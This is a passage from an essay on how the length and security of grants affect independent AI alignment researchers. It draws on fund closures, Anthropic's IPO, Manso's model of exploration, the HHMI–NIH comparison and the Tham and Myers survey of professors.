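Wentworth advised applicants that they might now be more likely to succeed if they asked for less money. A researcher with fixed living costs can do this mainly by asking for fewer months of funding, which leaves less time to earn the next renewal.

Open Philanthropy also offered to match donations to the Long-Term Future Fund, up to $3.5 million. Donors had used the full match by 21 December 2023, according to a comment on EA Funds' announcement that it was separating from Open Philanthropy. The money came too late for anyone whose grant had run out that summer and who had already taken another job.

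### AI share prices in late 2026

A funder can also close between one grant and the next. Giving What We Can noted that the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund both closed in 2026. EA Funds promised to answer everyone with a pending application to the Long-Term Future Fund, and passed applications on to other funders if the applicants had agreed. But a grantee whose work the old evaluators had followed for years may have to explain it from the beginning to a new funder.

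The successor fund may be less interested in supporting people who work outside organisations for many years. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* argues that the field already has many ways to find and train people but too few new organisations, and the fund will mainly support early-stage projects. Individuals can apply, but someone asking for a fourth year of funding for the same research will find it harder to describe the work as early-stage.

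Much more money may become available. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic reached a valuation of $1.5 trillion when its shares began trading in November. At that valuation, its seven co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity is worth $112 billion. In March, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the same pledge at about $37.8 billion, based on a valuation of $380 billion. The pledge's value roughly tripled in eight months, and it could fall just as quickly if the share price drops.

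Little of this money will help someone whose grant ends this winter. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring, and they may give to global health, animal welfare or political campaigns instead of alignment research.

TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* warned in September that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depended on those companies' value. If AI shares fell, less money would be available to check AI systems just as the case for checking them grew stronger. Coefficient Giving is partly protected, because most of its money so far has come from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's Facebook fortune. But the couple were also early investors in Anthropic, and Pollard reports that they moved their stake into a nonprofit last year. Jaan Tallinn invested in Anthropic too, so a researcher who hopes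 for money from both Moskovitz and Tallinn through Lightcone Commons would be relying on two donors with some exposure to Anthropic.

The comparison with FTX is imperfect. Jeff Kaufman, who works at SecureBio, told Transformer that nobody would claw back donations of legitimately earned Anthropic shares, even if the whole AI industry collapsed. This makes grants already paid fairly safe, but it doesn't protect their renewals.

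A fall in share prices needn't cause a shortage, either. If Anthropic lost half its value, it would still be worth $750 billion, nearly twice as much as in March. A shortage is more likely if funders make more grants in a good year than they can renew in an average one. Suppose a fund receives $8 million and gives 100 researchers $80,000 each for a year. If donations then fall by 30%, it can afford only 70 grants. Thirty researchers would lose their funding even if all 100 had done excellent work, and more would lose it if the fund also supported newcomers.

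Chen's warning about promises is most convincing here, because a fund that had promised all 100 researchers three years of support would have to break its word. A fund can avoid this by setting the money aside at the start. With the same $8 million, it could pay 50 researchers for two years instead of 100 for one, and their second year of funding wouldn't depend on share prices.

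## Howard Hughes investigators and NIH grantees: longer funding and riskier research

Paying 50 researchers for two years instead of 100 for one makes sense if the extra security leads them to attempt better research. Nobody seems to have measured this effect in alignment. But economists have a theory of why security could matter, and a well-known study compared biomedical scientists who had a lot of it with others who had less.

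### When a risky method is worth trying

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models someone who works for two periods and can either repeat a familiar method or try a new one. The new method looks worse at first, but if it works, it is better than the familiar one and the person can use it again in the second period. If it fails, they can go back to the familiar method. Manso calls trying the new method exploration and repeating the familiar one exploitation.

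Suppose the familiar method yields 1 per period. The new one has a 30% chance of success, in which case it yields 3 in each period. Otherwise it yields 0, and the researcher returns to the familiar method. If the researcher is sure of funding for both periods, exploring is worth on average

0.3 × (3 + 3) + 0.7 × (0 + 1) = 2.5,

compared with 2 for playing safe. If a failure in the first period ends the funding, exploring is worth only

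0.3 × (3 + 3) + 0.7 × 0 = 1.8.

The safe choice is now better, even though the new method is as promising as before. With these payoffs, a researcher with secure funding should explore whenever the chance of success is above 20%, while one who would lose the funding after a failure should explore only if the chance is above 33%.

Longer funding doesn't help if the first failure still ends it. Under that rule, exploring would be worth 9 over ten periods and playing safe 10. If the researcher could carry on after a failure, exploring would be worth 15.3. Exploring can be the better choice even if the funder doesn't continue every grant after a failure. In the two-period example, a researcher who fails needs more than about a 29% chance of keeping the funding.

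In Manso's full model, the person being funded can also shirk, so a funder that forgave every failure would end up paying some people to do nothing. The best contract therefore tolerates early failure and rewards later success. Someone who fails first and succeeds later earns more than someone who does the reverse. The funder also has to commit in advance, because it may be tempted to stop funding after an early failure. Prompt feedback helps people drop bad ideas sooner.

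In this model, the threat of losing funding increases exploration by discouraging shirking, but it also reduces exploration by pushing people towards the familiar method. Either effect can be stronger. Maurer and Scotchmer's model, in which the prospect of renewal gives researchers a reason to work, includes only the first effect, as does much of Carnehl and colleagues' case for paying grants in stages.

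Manso was thinking mainly of company executives. He cites studies that found more innovation in firms whose investors tolerated failure, and in places where the law made it harder to fire employees. Scientists are a closer comparison for alignment researchers.

### Two ways of paying biomedical scientists

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) is a US non-profit that employs biomedical scientists, whom it calls investigators, while they keep their university posts and labs. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared these investigators with scientists who relied mainly on NIH funding. HHMI's rules were close to what Manso's theory recommends.

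| | NIH's R01 grant | HHMI investigator appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Usual term | Three to five years | Five years |
| What the funder chooses | A project | A person |
| Time to review a renewal | At least three months | Six weeks |
| First renewal | As strict as any other | Lenient |
| After a refusal | Funding stops | Two more years of funding |

To renew their funding, Howard Hughes investigators submitted their five best papers from the past five years and a short proposal, then defended their work before a panel of leading scientists. The median investigator published 25 papers in the first five years, so 20 of them could prove unimportant without hurting the application. NIH reviewers expected a much fuller list of accomplishments.

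Azoulay and colleagues checked whether the first review was lenient. HHMI ended 15.5% of appointments at the first review and 28.3% of the remaining ones at the second. Investigators who had published more weren't more likely to pass the first review, but they were more likely to pass the second. At the second review, each additional paper among the most cited 1% in the life sciences was associated with a chance of renewal about five percentage points higher, compared with about two points for papers in general. Investigators who failed the first review after a five-year term still received seven years of total funding.

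Funding people instead of projects may matter as much as tolerating failure. Azoulay and colleagues extended Manso's model to a researcher who must keep to the proposed project for both periods. In the numerical example, if the new method failed, this researcher would get nothing in either period, so exploring would again be worth 1.8. A secure two-year grant for a fixed project can therefore discourage exploration as much as a grant that ends after a failure. Capecchi avoided this constraint by ignoring his reviewers' advice.

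### What changed after appointment

The study compared 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 biomedical scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. These prizes were quite small, for example $60,000 a year for four years, so the winners still needed NIH grants to run their labs. An earlier version of the study also used 92 holders of unusually long NIH awards, but the revised version has no results for them. Those results might have helped separate the effect of long funding from the effect of everything else HHMI offered.

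The investigators were already ahead when HHMI chose them. On average they had 8.5 papers in the most cited 1%, while the prize winners had 3.7. Azoulay and colleagues therefore estimated each scientist's probability p of becoming an investigator, using earlier highly cited papers, NIH funding, sex, degree, career age and type of lab. They gave each prize winner a weight proportional to

p / (1 − p).

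A prize winner with a 50% chance of appointment has a weight of 1 and one with a 10% chance has a weight of 0.11, so the first counts nine times as much. This weighting makes the comparison group more like the investigators. Azoulay and colleagues then compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments, which removes fixed differences between people, such as talent or ambition. They left out four investigators whose records were too strong for any comparison and 45 prize winners who had almost no chance of appointment.

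The table shows how many more papers HHMI investigators published under three of the methods, converted from the published estimates.

| Type of paper | Simple comparison of the groups | Comparison of changes, unweighted | Comparison of changes, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 52% | 19% | 39% |
| Most cited 25% | 67% | 24% | 31% |
| Most cited 5% | 108% | 34% | 55% |
| Most cited 1% | 162% | 44% | 97% |

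Azoulay and colleagues prefer the estimate in the last column, which suggests that HHMI nearly doubled its investigators' output of the most influential papers. But this estimate is very imprecise, and its standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 23% to 215% for the increase.

The investigators did no better than the weighted prize winners for the first three years after appointment, and pulled ahead only after four or five. HHMI would therefore have seen no benefit if it had judged its programme within three years. Azoulay and colleagues also talked to eight current and former investigators. Some had switched to a different disease, model organism or discipline, while others had waited until their first renewal before trying anything very new.

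### Failures and new topics

Riskier research should produce more failures as well as more successes. Azoulay and colleagues measured failures by counting a paper as a flop if it ranked lower for citations than anything the scientist had published before the appointment. One investigator, Iva Greenwald, published three flops between 1995 and 2006, but they ranked between the 32nd and 50th percentiles of life science papers, just below her least cited earlier paper at the 52nd. She also published three more papers in the top 1%.

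HHMI investigators had about 31 to 41% more flops than prize winners, depending on the method. Azoulay and colleagues see this as evidence that the investigators took more risks, and as hard to reconcile with the view that HHMI simply picked the best scientists and took credit for their success.

But the investigators also published more papers overall than the prize winners, which gave them more chances to flop. They had 26% more papers and 31% more flops with one set of weights, and 25% more papers and 37% more flops with the other. The proportion of their papers that flopped was about 4 to 9% higher than the prize winners', and in the simple comparison it was lower. A count of papers in the bottom quarter for citations showed no clear increase either. The evidence that investigators failed more often is much weaker than the evidence that they succeeded more often.

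The evidence on new topics is mixed too. Azoulay and colleagues compared the keywords that the US National Library of Medicine assigns to scientists' earlier and later papers. About 8.5% of the keywords on an investigator's later papers had also appeared on their earlier ones, compared with 10.4% for prize winners. The difference remained after weighting, so investigators seem to have moved further from their old subjects. Their work also attracted citations from a wider range of journals.

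Investigators' keywords were also 2.7% newer, or about seven months on an average age of 23 years. This difference is small, and it can't be distinguished from zero in the unweighted comparison of changes. José Luis Ricón, who reviewed the study on his blog Nintil, called it negligible because he misread the proportional estimate of 0.027 as years.

When HHMI investigators applied for R01 grants, NIH panels gave them worse scores than they gave prize winners. This could mean that reviewers disliked the investigators' more adventurous proposals, which would be consistent with the experiment by Boudreau and colleagues. Azoulay and colleagues also suggest that people with secure HHMI money may have put less effort into their applications.

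### Better funding or better scientists?

Ricón suspects the 97% increase may be too good to be true. He accepts that the data are compatible with it, but doesn't think they justify strong conclusions about HHMI. He found more than 400 publications that cited the study, but no serious attempt to criticise it.

Ricón's main objection is that HHMI's panels looked closely at each finalist's work and plans, whereas Azoulay and colleagues had to predict the panels' choices from career statistics. Their model explained only about 16% of the variation in who got an appointment, and Ricón doubts that the rest was luck. If the panels could spot people who were about to do outstanding work, those people might have done it without HHMI's money.

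Ricón compares the problem to choosing fund managers by their past returns. Some managers with excellent records are skilled and others have been lucky, but the lucky ones soon fall back towards the average. HHMI's panels may have been good at picking the skilled scientists, while the weights gave extra influence to prize winners who had merely had a few good years. The weighted prize winners did publish fewer highly cited papers later, which would make HHMI's effect look larger than it was.

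A rough calculation supports this worry. Before their appointments, investigators averaged 2.3 times as many papers in the top 1% as prize winners did. Subtracting those early papers from the career totals gives a ratio of 3.0 for the later years, an increase of only about 30%. Most of the jump to 97% comes from adjusting who counts in the comparison group.

Azoulay and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. The two groups started with similar records on the newness of their topics and how widely other fields cited their work, so the investigators weren't obviously more adventurous. Scientists also couldn't apply to HHMI at the time. Universities could nominate only a few, which made it harder for scientists already inclined to explore to select themselves. Ricón replies that universities knew what HHMI liked and would have nominated such people anyway.

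The unweighted estimate of 44% seems a better starting point than 97%, though it too may partly reflect the panels' skill at picking people. Only a randomised trial could show how much. HHMI could have run one by drawing lots among the finalists it found hardest to rank.

### Money, prestige and length in one package

Even if HHMI's support caused all of the increase, the study can't show which part of that support mattered, because investigators got several things at once: longer terms, a lenient first review, expert feedback, freedom to change projects, temporary funding if they weren't renewed, and much more money.

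Money could also explain the investigators' results, since HHMI gave them generous budgets and many also held NIH grants. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that investigators published no more papers per dollar than scientists on NIH money. They cite research in which larger R01 funding had little effect on citations, but warn that it covered a different group of scientists.

HHMI's name might also have attracted attention to the papers. Azoulay, Toby Stuart and Yanbo Wang tested this with papers that investigators had published before their appointment. The papers hadn't changed, so any jump in citations would come from prestige. They found only a small, short-lived increase, which was larger for scientists who had been less well known. Extra citations from prestige therefore explain little of the difference, but prestige could also help an investigator recruit. Investigators trained an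 average of 1.1 people who later won one of the early-career prizes, compared with 0.2 for the prize winners in the study. Better students may have come to HHMI labs and done some of the work that made the labs look good.

The effect of funding length is especially hard to separate because HHMI set initial terms by academic rank. Assistant professors got three years and full professors got seven, so comparing them would mix up the effects of length and seniority. The three-year and seven-year groups were also small, with only about 11 people each, or about 15% of the investigators. The other 70% had five-year terms.

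NIH's Pioneer Award provides a rough test of whether longer funding matters. Like HHMI, it funds people instead of projects, but for no more than five years, while HHMI investigators could usually expect well over a decade. In an evaluation that Ricón describes, 94 experts rated papers by 35 scientists who won the award between 2004 and 2006, along with papers by several comparison groups. Across all the measures, Ricón judged the Pioneers roughly equal to HHMI investigators and better than the finalists who did not win. The finalists did better than similar scientists with R01 grants.

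HHMI investigators were not clearly ahead of the Pioneers, as they should have been if the length of funding mattered most. Five years may be enough to get most of the benefit, though NIH and HHMI had chosen different people. The freedom seems to have been useful. Of 21 Pioneers interviewed, seven said they had changed their original plan and six thought their project had failed.

The award also cost NIH about as much as two ordinary grants. Equally expensive sets of ordinary grants, chosen at random, usually earned more citations in total, though the Pioneers did better on very highly cited papers. Most unsuccessful applicants (80%) still pursued their idea at least in part, using other grants or working unfunded, so the award may not have been essential to many of the projects it paid for.

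Some theory supports many short grants instead. Ricón cites a model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues in which a funder gets the most breakthroughs by starting many projects and stopping those that don't show early promise. He objects that the model treats the set of projects as fixed. Researchers decide what to propose partly by how long they expect to have, so a funder known for stopping projects early would receive fewer slow, ambitious proposals. Lena makes the same choice when she picks the problem that can produce a result in six weeks over the one that needs seven months.

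Canada's health research agency used to give individual researchers seven-year grants, but ended them because of inequalities by gender, subject and institution. These grants could have provided better evidence, but Ricón found no analysis of whether they had led to better science.

### Current terms at HHMI and NIH

HHMI has since lengthened its terms and now appoints investigators for seven years at a time, with no limit on renewals. It pays their full salary and benefits and gives them a research budget, while they keep their academic post. Candidates must have held their first independent faculty position for at least seven years. HHMI holds the competition only once every five years, according to UC Davis Health.

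HHMI still supports investigators after a failed review. Under its *Investigator Phase-out and Gift Options*, they keep their full salary and an unchanged lab budget for two more years. An investigator who has already passed at least two reviews can instead request a final term of up to five years without another full review. This choice is binding, so investigators can't use it as a safety net and then compete for renewal.

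HHMI's Freeman Hrabowski Scholars programme funds early-career scientists, who are closer in career stage to alignment researchers. But it still provides five years of salary and research money, renewable once, and requires scholars to hold an academic post.

The gap in length between HHMI appointments and NIH grants has narrowed. Azoulay and colleagues described the typical R01 as a three-year grant, based on records going back to 1970. Ricón found that fewer than 10% of R01s now run for three years or less, and that five years is usual. The chances of renewal still differ widely. Ricón put the chance of renewing an R01 at about 30% the first time, compared with more than 80% for an HHMI appointment.

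New NIH grants have also become harder to get. *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026), a report by the AAMC, the association of US medical schools, found that NIH made fewer awards in the 2025 financial year than in 2024, and fewer again in 2026. Applicants also waited longer. NIH still committed its whole budget in both years, but Kim (2026) reported in *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show* that the stable total hides deeper disruption.

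One likely reason for the fall in awards is NIH's move towards paying for several years of a grant at the start instead of one year at a time, which Berg (2026) examines in *Understanding and Modeling NIH Research Grant Success Rates*. Suppose an agency has $100 million for new grants that each cost $500,000 a year for five years. It can start 200 grants if it pays only for the first year now, but just 40 if it pays for all five. Paying for all five means those 40 scientists don't have to worry about next year's budget and the agency has fewer old commitments to pay later, but in the meantime it funds 160 fewer scientists.

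### A researcher without a post

We can't tell directly from either funder's terms what would happen if Lena got two years instead of six months. HHMI investigators and most R01 holders have university jobs. If they lose their funding, they may have to shrink or close their lab, but many still have a salary and colleagues, whereas Lena would lose her income. The threat of refusal should therefore push her towards safe work more strongly than it pushes a professor, and secure funding might change her behaviour more.

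A lab can also spread its risks. An HHMI investigator typically leads 10 to 25 people, who can work on safe and risky projects at the same time. If one project fails, the others still produce papers for the next review. Lena works alone and has time for only one serious project, so she can't do this. A longer grant would let her recover from one failure, but she still couldn't run several projects at once.

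On the other hand, tolerating failure costs a funder more when it knows less about the people it supports. In the two-period example, suppose that a share b of grantees would produce nothing whichever method they tried. If the funder guarantees two periods, everyone else explores and the average output per period of funding is

1.25 × (1 − b).

If the funder stops after a failure, everyone else plays safe, but it pays the unproductive people only once. The average is then

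2(1 − b) / (2 − b).

The guarantee gives better results as long as b is below 40%. HHMI chooses established scientists with excellent records, so its b should be well below that. For a small fund making first grants to people with little published work, b may not be that low, which strengthens the case for keeping first grants short.

HHMI's transitional funding would be easier for a small fund to copy than its seven-year terms. In the 1990s, an investigator whom HHMI declined to renew after a five-year term typically got two more years of funding, or 40% of the term. For Lena's 182-day grant, 40% would be 73 days, one day more than she would need to apply to another fund and receive the money. Her living costs for those days would be about $13,600, which her fund would have to pay only if it declined to renew her grant.

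## A survey experiment on grant length: what professors say they would do

HHMI investigators got longer funding together with more money, prestige and freedom, so their results can't show the effect of the extra years alone. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Tham and Myers (2023) asked professors what they would do with hypothetical grants. Because the grants weren't real, the researchers could vary length and money separately and at random.

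Kyle Myers also wrote the paper on grant contests discussed earlier, and Wei Yang Tham worked with him at Harvard Business School. Their study doesn't seem to have appeared in a journal. *Kyle Roy Myers*, his author page in the economics research database RePEc, still listed it only as a working paper in 2026. Myers, Tham and colleagues (2026) did publish the survey it draws on in a journal article, *The national survey of academic researchers*.

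### Two changes out of five

The survey team collected 264,036 email addresses of professors at about 150 of the US universities that spend most on research. Between October 2022 and March 2023 they wrote to a random half, and 4,388 people (3.3%) completed the survey. Tham and Myers used the answers of the 4,175 who did at least some research. Of these, 59% had tenure (a permanent post), and the rest were working towards a tenure decision or on other contracts.

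Each professor imagined having just received a grant of random size ($100,000 to $2 million) and length (two to ten years). They then picked the two most important changes the grant would make possible, from a list of five. The table, converted from the published estimates, shows how the answers shifted when the grant was twice as long or twice as large.

| Change | Share who picked it | Twice the length | Twice the money |
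|---|---|---|---|
| Make ongoing projects bigger | 61% | +1.2 points | +1.8 points |
| Pursue riskier projects | 53% | +0.8 | +1.2 |
| Work faster | 36% | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Pursue projects less related to current work | 33% | +0.6 | −1.1 |
| Be more accurate or reliable | 17% | +1.2 | −0.2 |

Only three of these ten effects are statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Longer grants and larger grants both made professors care less about speed, and larger grants made them more likely to expand their existing work. Tham and Myers infer that scientists often race each other for funding. A longer grant might therefore relieve some of the pressure on Lena to choose the problem she can finish in six weeks, but doubling the length changed the answer of only about four professors in a hundred.

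Companies that come into money tend to explore new directions, but these professors said that with more money they would lean towards their existing projects. Tham and Myers suggest that a new project may need something scarce, such as a postdoc with the right skills, which a bigger budget can't quickly buy. If the professors would do what they say, money alone probably doesn't explain why HHMI investigators moved further from their old subjects.

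All the effects are small. NIH has a type of grant that is about 30% longer and 15% smaller than the R01. By these estimates, switching from the R01 to that grant would change the share of professors picking any of the five answers by at most about one percentage point. Changing a share by ten points would take roughly eight more years or $2 million more.

### Tenured professors answered differently

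On average, longer grants had no clear effect on risk-taking, but tenured and untenured professors responded in opposite directions. In one estimate, doubling the length made tenured professors about three percentage points more likely to pick riskier projects and everyone else about four points less likely. Respondents had to pick exactly two changes, so some untenured professors may have left out riskier projects because another change was more important to them, not because they would take less risk.

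Tenured professors were also more likely to pick riskier projects when given an average grant (59%, compared with 47% of other professors). That 12-point gap is about four times the effect of doubling grant length on tenured professors. Some of the gap may come from age, or from the kind of person who gets tenure.

Tham and Myers conclude that grant length and job security reinforce each other. A professor whose contract is up for renewal in two years needs results by then, whether the grant lasts five years or ten. Myers and colleagues report that respondents' contracts outside the tenure track ran for a little over two years on average, and that professors on the tenure track were just under three years from their tenure decision.

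Suppose a grant ends in G years and the employer's next review is in J years. The time the professor has to produce something is then

min(G, J).

If J is 2.5, the time stays at 2.5 when the grant doubles from four years to eight. For a tenured professor, no J matters much, so the time doubles with the grant. This would also help explain the HHMI result, because most investigators either had a secure university post or could expect to get one.

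### What a year is worth

In the second experiment, an anonymous donor offered each professor a choice of two grants. One lasted two to five years and had a stated amount. The other lasted six to ten years, and the professor filled in the amount that would make it equally attractive. All the money would arrive at once, and anything unspent at the end would be lost.

The shorter grant averaged $782,000 over 3.5 years. Professors wanted an average of $607,000 for an eight-year grant. They would give up about $175,000 for another 4.5 years, or about $39,000 for each added year.

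Tham and Myers fitted a simple formula to the answers. A grant of A dollars over D years is worth

v = αA^γ D^(1−γ),

where α is how much the researcher values grants in general and γ is the weight on money as opposed to time. They estimated γ at 0.77, which makes 1% more money worth about as much as 3.3% more time. A researcher who has A₁ dollars for D₁ years would accept a grant of D₂ years instead if it came with at least

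A₂ = A₁(D₁/D₂)^((1−γ)/γ).

By this formula, a professor would give up 7% of the average grant, or $57,000, to extend it from 3.5 years to 4.5, and 19% of any grant to double its length.

NIH has offered scientists a similar trade since 2015. The longer grants mentioned above gave them 30% more time but an estimated 10 to 20% less money. According to the formula, that much extra time is worth giving up only 8% of the money. Some scientists were glad of the stability anyway, while others feared they would have to lay people off.

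In the model behind the formula, extra time is valuable even if the total grant stays the same, because the first dollars a lab spends in a year achieve more than the last ones. Suppose that spending an amount a in one year produces a^κ of research. If κ is 0.5, doubling a one-year grant produces 41% more research, and so does spreading the original sum evenly over two years. If the work can absorb a lot of money at once, so that κ is 0.8, doubling the money adds 74% and the second year adds only 15%.

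The model predicts that researchers will value money more, relative to time, if their work is expensive, if grants pay their own salaries, or if they are impatient or comfortable with risk. The answers fitted these predictions, using age as a proxy for impatience. When Tham and Myers combined these traits with fundraising skill, the amount of grant money professors would give up for an extra year ranged from $44,000 in the fifth of the sample keenest on money to $71,000 in the fifth keenest on time.

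The evidence on fundraising is less consistent. In the full sample, people who found it hard to raise money valued time more, as the model predicts. But an earlier analysis by Tham and Myers, with 3,281 respondents, suggested the opposite.

The model also leaves out uncertainty about future funding, although researchers told Tham and Myers that this was one reason they liked longer grants. It was also Carey's main reason for wanting them. Professors may have considered this uncertainty in their answers, but the model can't be used to work out how much of the $57,000 reflects it.

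### Lena has no other salary

The formula gives an unrealistic result for Lena, who has $40,000 for six months. It implies that she would accept $32,400 for a year, but she needs $34,000 for just six months of living costs and tax. Professors can make a research budget last longer because a university pays most of their salary. Grants covered about 16% of the average respondent's pay, while they cover all of Lena's.

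For her, a longer grant also has to be larger. If we add the two effects in the table, doubling both length and money moves the average professor two points towards riskier projects and nearly six points away from speed.

Lena has no job security at all, so the professors in the sample closest to her are probably those outside the tenure track, who depend on contracts that run out. Longer grants increased their interest in risk less than they did for the other respondents. A somewhat longer grant may also change little for Lena by itself, since with twelve months instead of six, she would still have to look for money before the year was out.

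But the untenured professors faced a review by their employer regardless of the grant's length, and Lena has no employer. Her only deadline is the end of her grant, so extending it from six months to two years would give her four times as long to produce something, much as it would for a tenured professor. A grant long enough to serve as job security might therefore change her research more than the survey suggests, though unlike tenure, that security would end with the grant.

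We can't tell from the survey which of these is right. Both could be, since another six months might do very little even if another two years would do a great deal. The shortest imaginary grant lasted two years and the smallest was $100,000, so nearly everything that funds like the Long-Term Future Fund pay to individuals falls outside the range that Tham and Myers tested.

The results also call for caution because the professors' answers had no consequences for them, and each professor decided what "riskier" meant. Fast Grants recipients had predicted much larger changes in their own work when asked about freedom instead of length, but they were guessing too. Respondents had publication and grant records much like those of other professors, but medical schools and adjunct or clinical staff were under-represented. Many adjunct and clinical staff are on the kind of contract that matters most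 here.

Perhaps the survey should have asked lab staff instead of professors. Lab heads interviewed for *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024) said that when grant money was tight, staff such as technicians and postdocs were often the first to go. One technician had moved to another job by the time the lab's funding came through. Lena's position is closer to the technician's than to the professor's.

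### Job security, refusals and risk since 2024

No funder seems to have randomly assigned the length of real grants. Carnehl and colleagues say more research is needed on how different stages of funding affect each other. The newer studies look instead at job security and at what happens to risky work when it comes up for renewal.

*Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) followed 12,611 US academics from five years before they got tenure to five years after. About two-thirds took up at least one new topic afterwards, though almost all kept working on an old one too. More of their papers combined earlier research in unusual ways, but fewer were among the most cited 5% in their field.

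This fits the idea that security encourages risk, but HHMI investigators had produced more highly cited papers, not fewer. Under Manso's theory, a possible reason for the difference is that HHMI rewarded later success with renewals, whereas tenure mostly just protects people who fail. The evidence is only a correlation. Novelty rose gradually, with no jump at tenure, so the rise may partly reflect age and experience. The study also left out people who were refused tenure.

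Renewals provide a stronger argument for longer grants. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) found that NIH renewed riskier grants markedly less often, and that the penalty was larger for new investigators. The study covered more than 100,000 R01 grants and measured risk in four ways, including how far the work departed from the investigator's earlier research and whether its results were extreme. *Funding Breakthrough Research. An Update and Research Agenda* (Franzoni and Veugelers, 2025) puts the reduction in the renewal rate at 4 to 9.5%.

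A researcher on short grants faces this seemingly modest effect repeatedly. In the earlier example, each renewal has an 80% chance of success. If risky work lowers that chance by 9.5%, it falls to 72.4%.

| Length of each grant | Three unbroken years, ordinary work | Three unbroken years, risky work |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 33% | 20% |
| 12 months | 64% | 52% |
| 36 months | 100% | 100% |

Choosing risky work cuts a researcher's chance of lasting three years by about two-fifths on six-month grants and by less than a fifth on yearly grants. Evaluators of alignment grants may be more lenient toward risky work than NIH's reviewers. Oliver Habryka and Adam Gleave both made allowances for risk.

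A refusal can also change what people work on next. Franzoni and Veugelers describe a study that Veugelers and two colleagues did of applicants to the European Research Council, which says it wants high-risk research. Winning a grant had no clear effect on the novelty of established scientists' work. Early-career winners did more novel work than unsuccessful early-career applicants, but partly because the unsuccessful ones switched to safer topics, apparently to prepare for another attempt.

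A grant that worked like tenure would also protect people who did very little. In *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, Gross and Bergstrom (2024) reach this conclusion, which is similar to Manso's, for a scientific community that can see whether a project failed but not why.

A trial would settle more than another survey, but it would have to be large. Suppose that 47% of researchers on short grants choose a risky project, the same share as among the untenured professors, and that longer grants raise this to 57%. A funder would need about 390 researchers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A fund that makes 25 grants a year would take 31 years to enroll all 780, so several funders would have to run the trial together.
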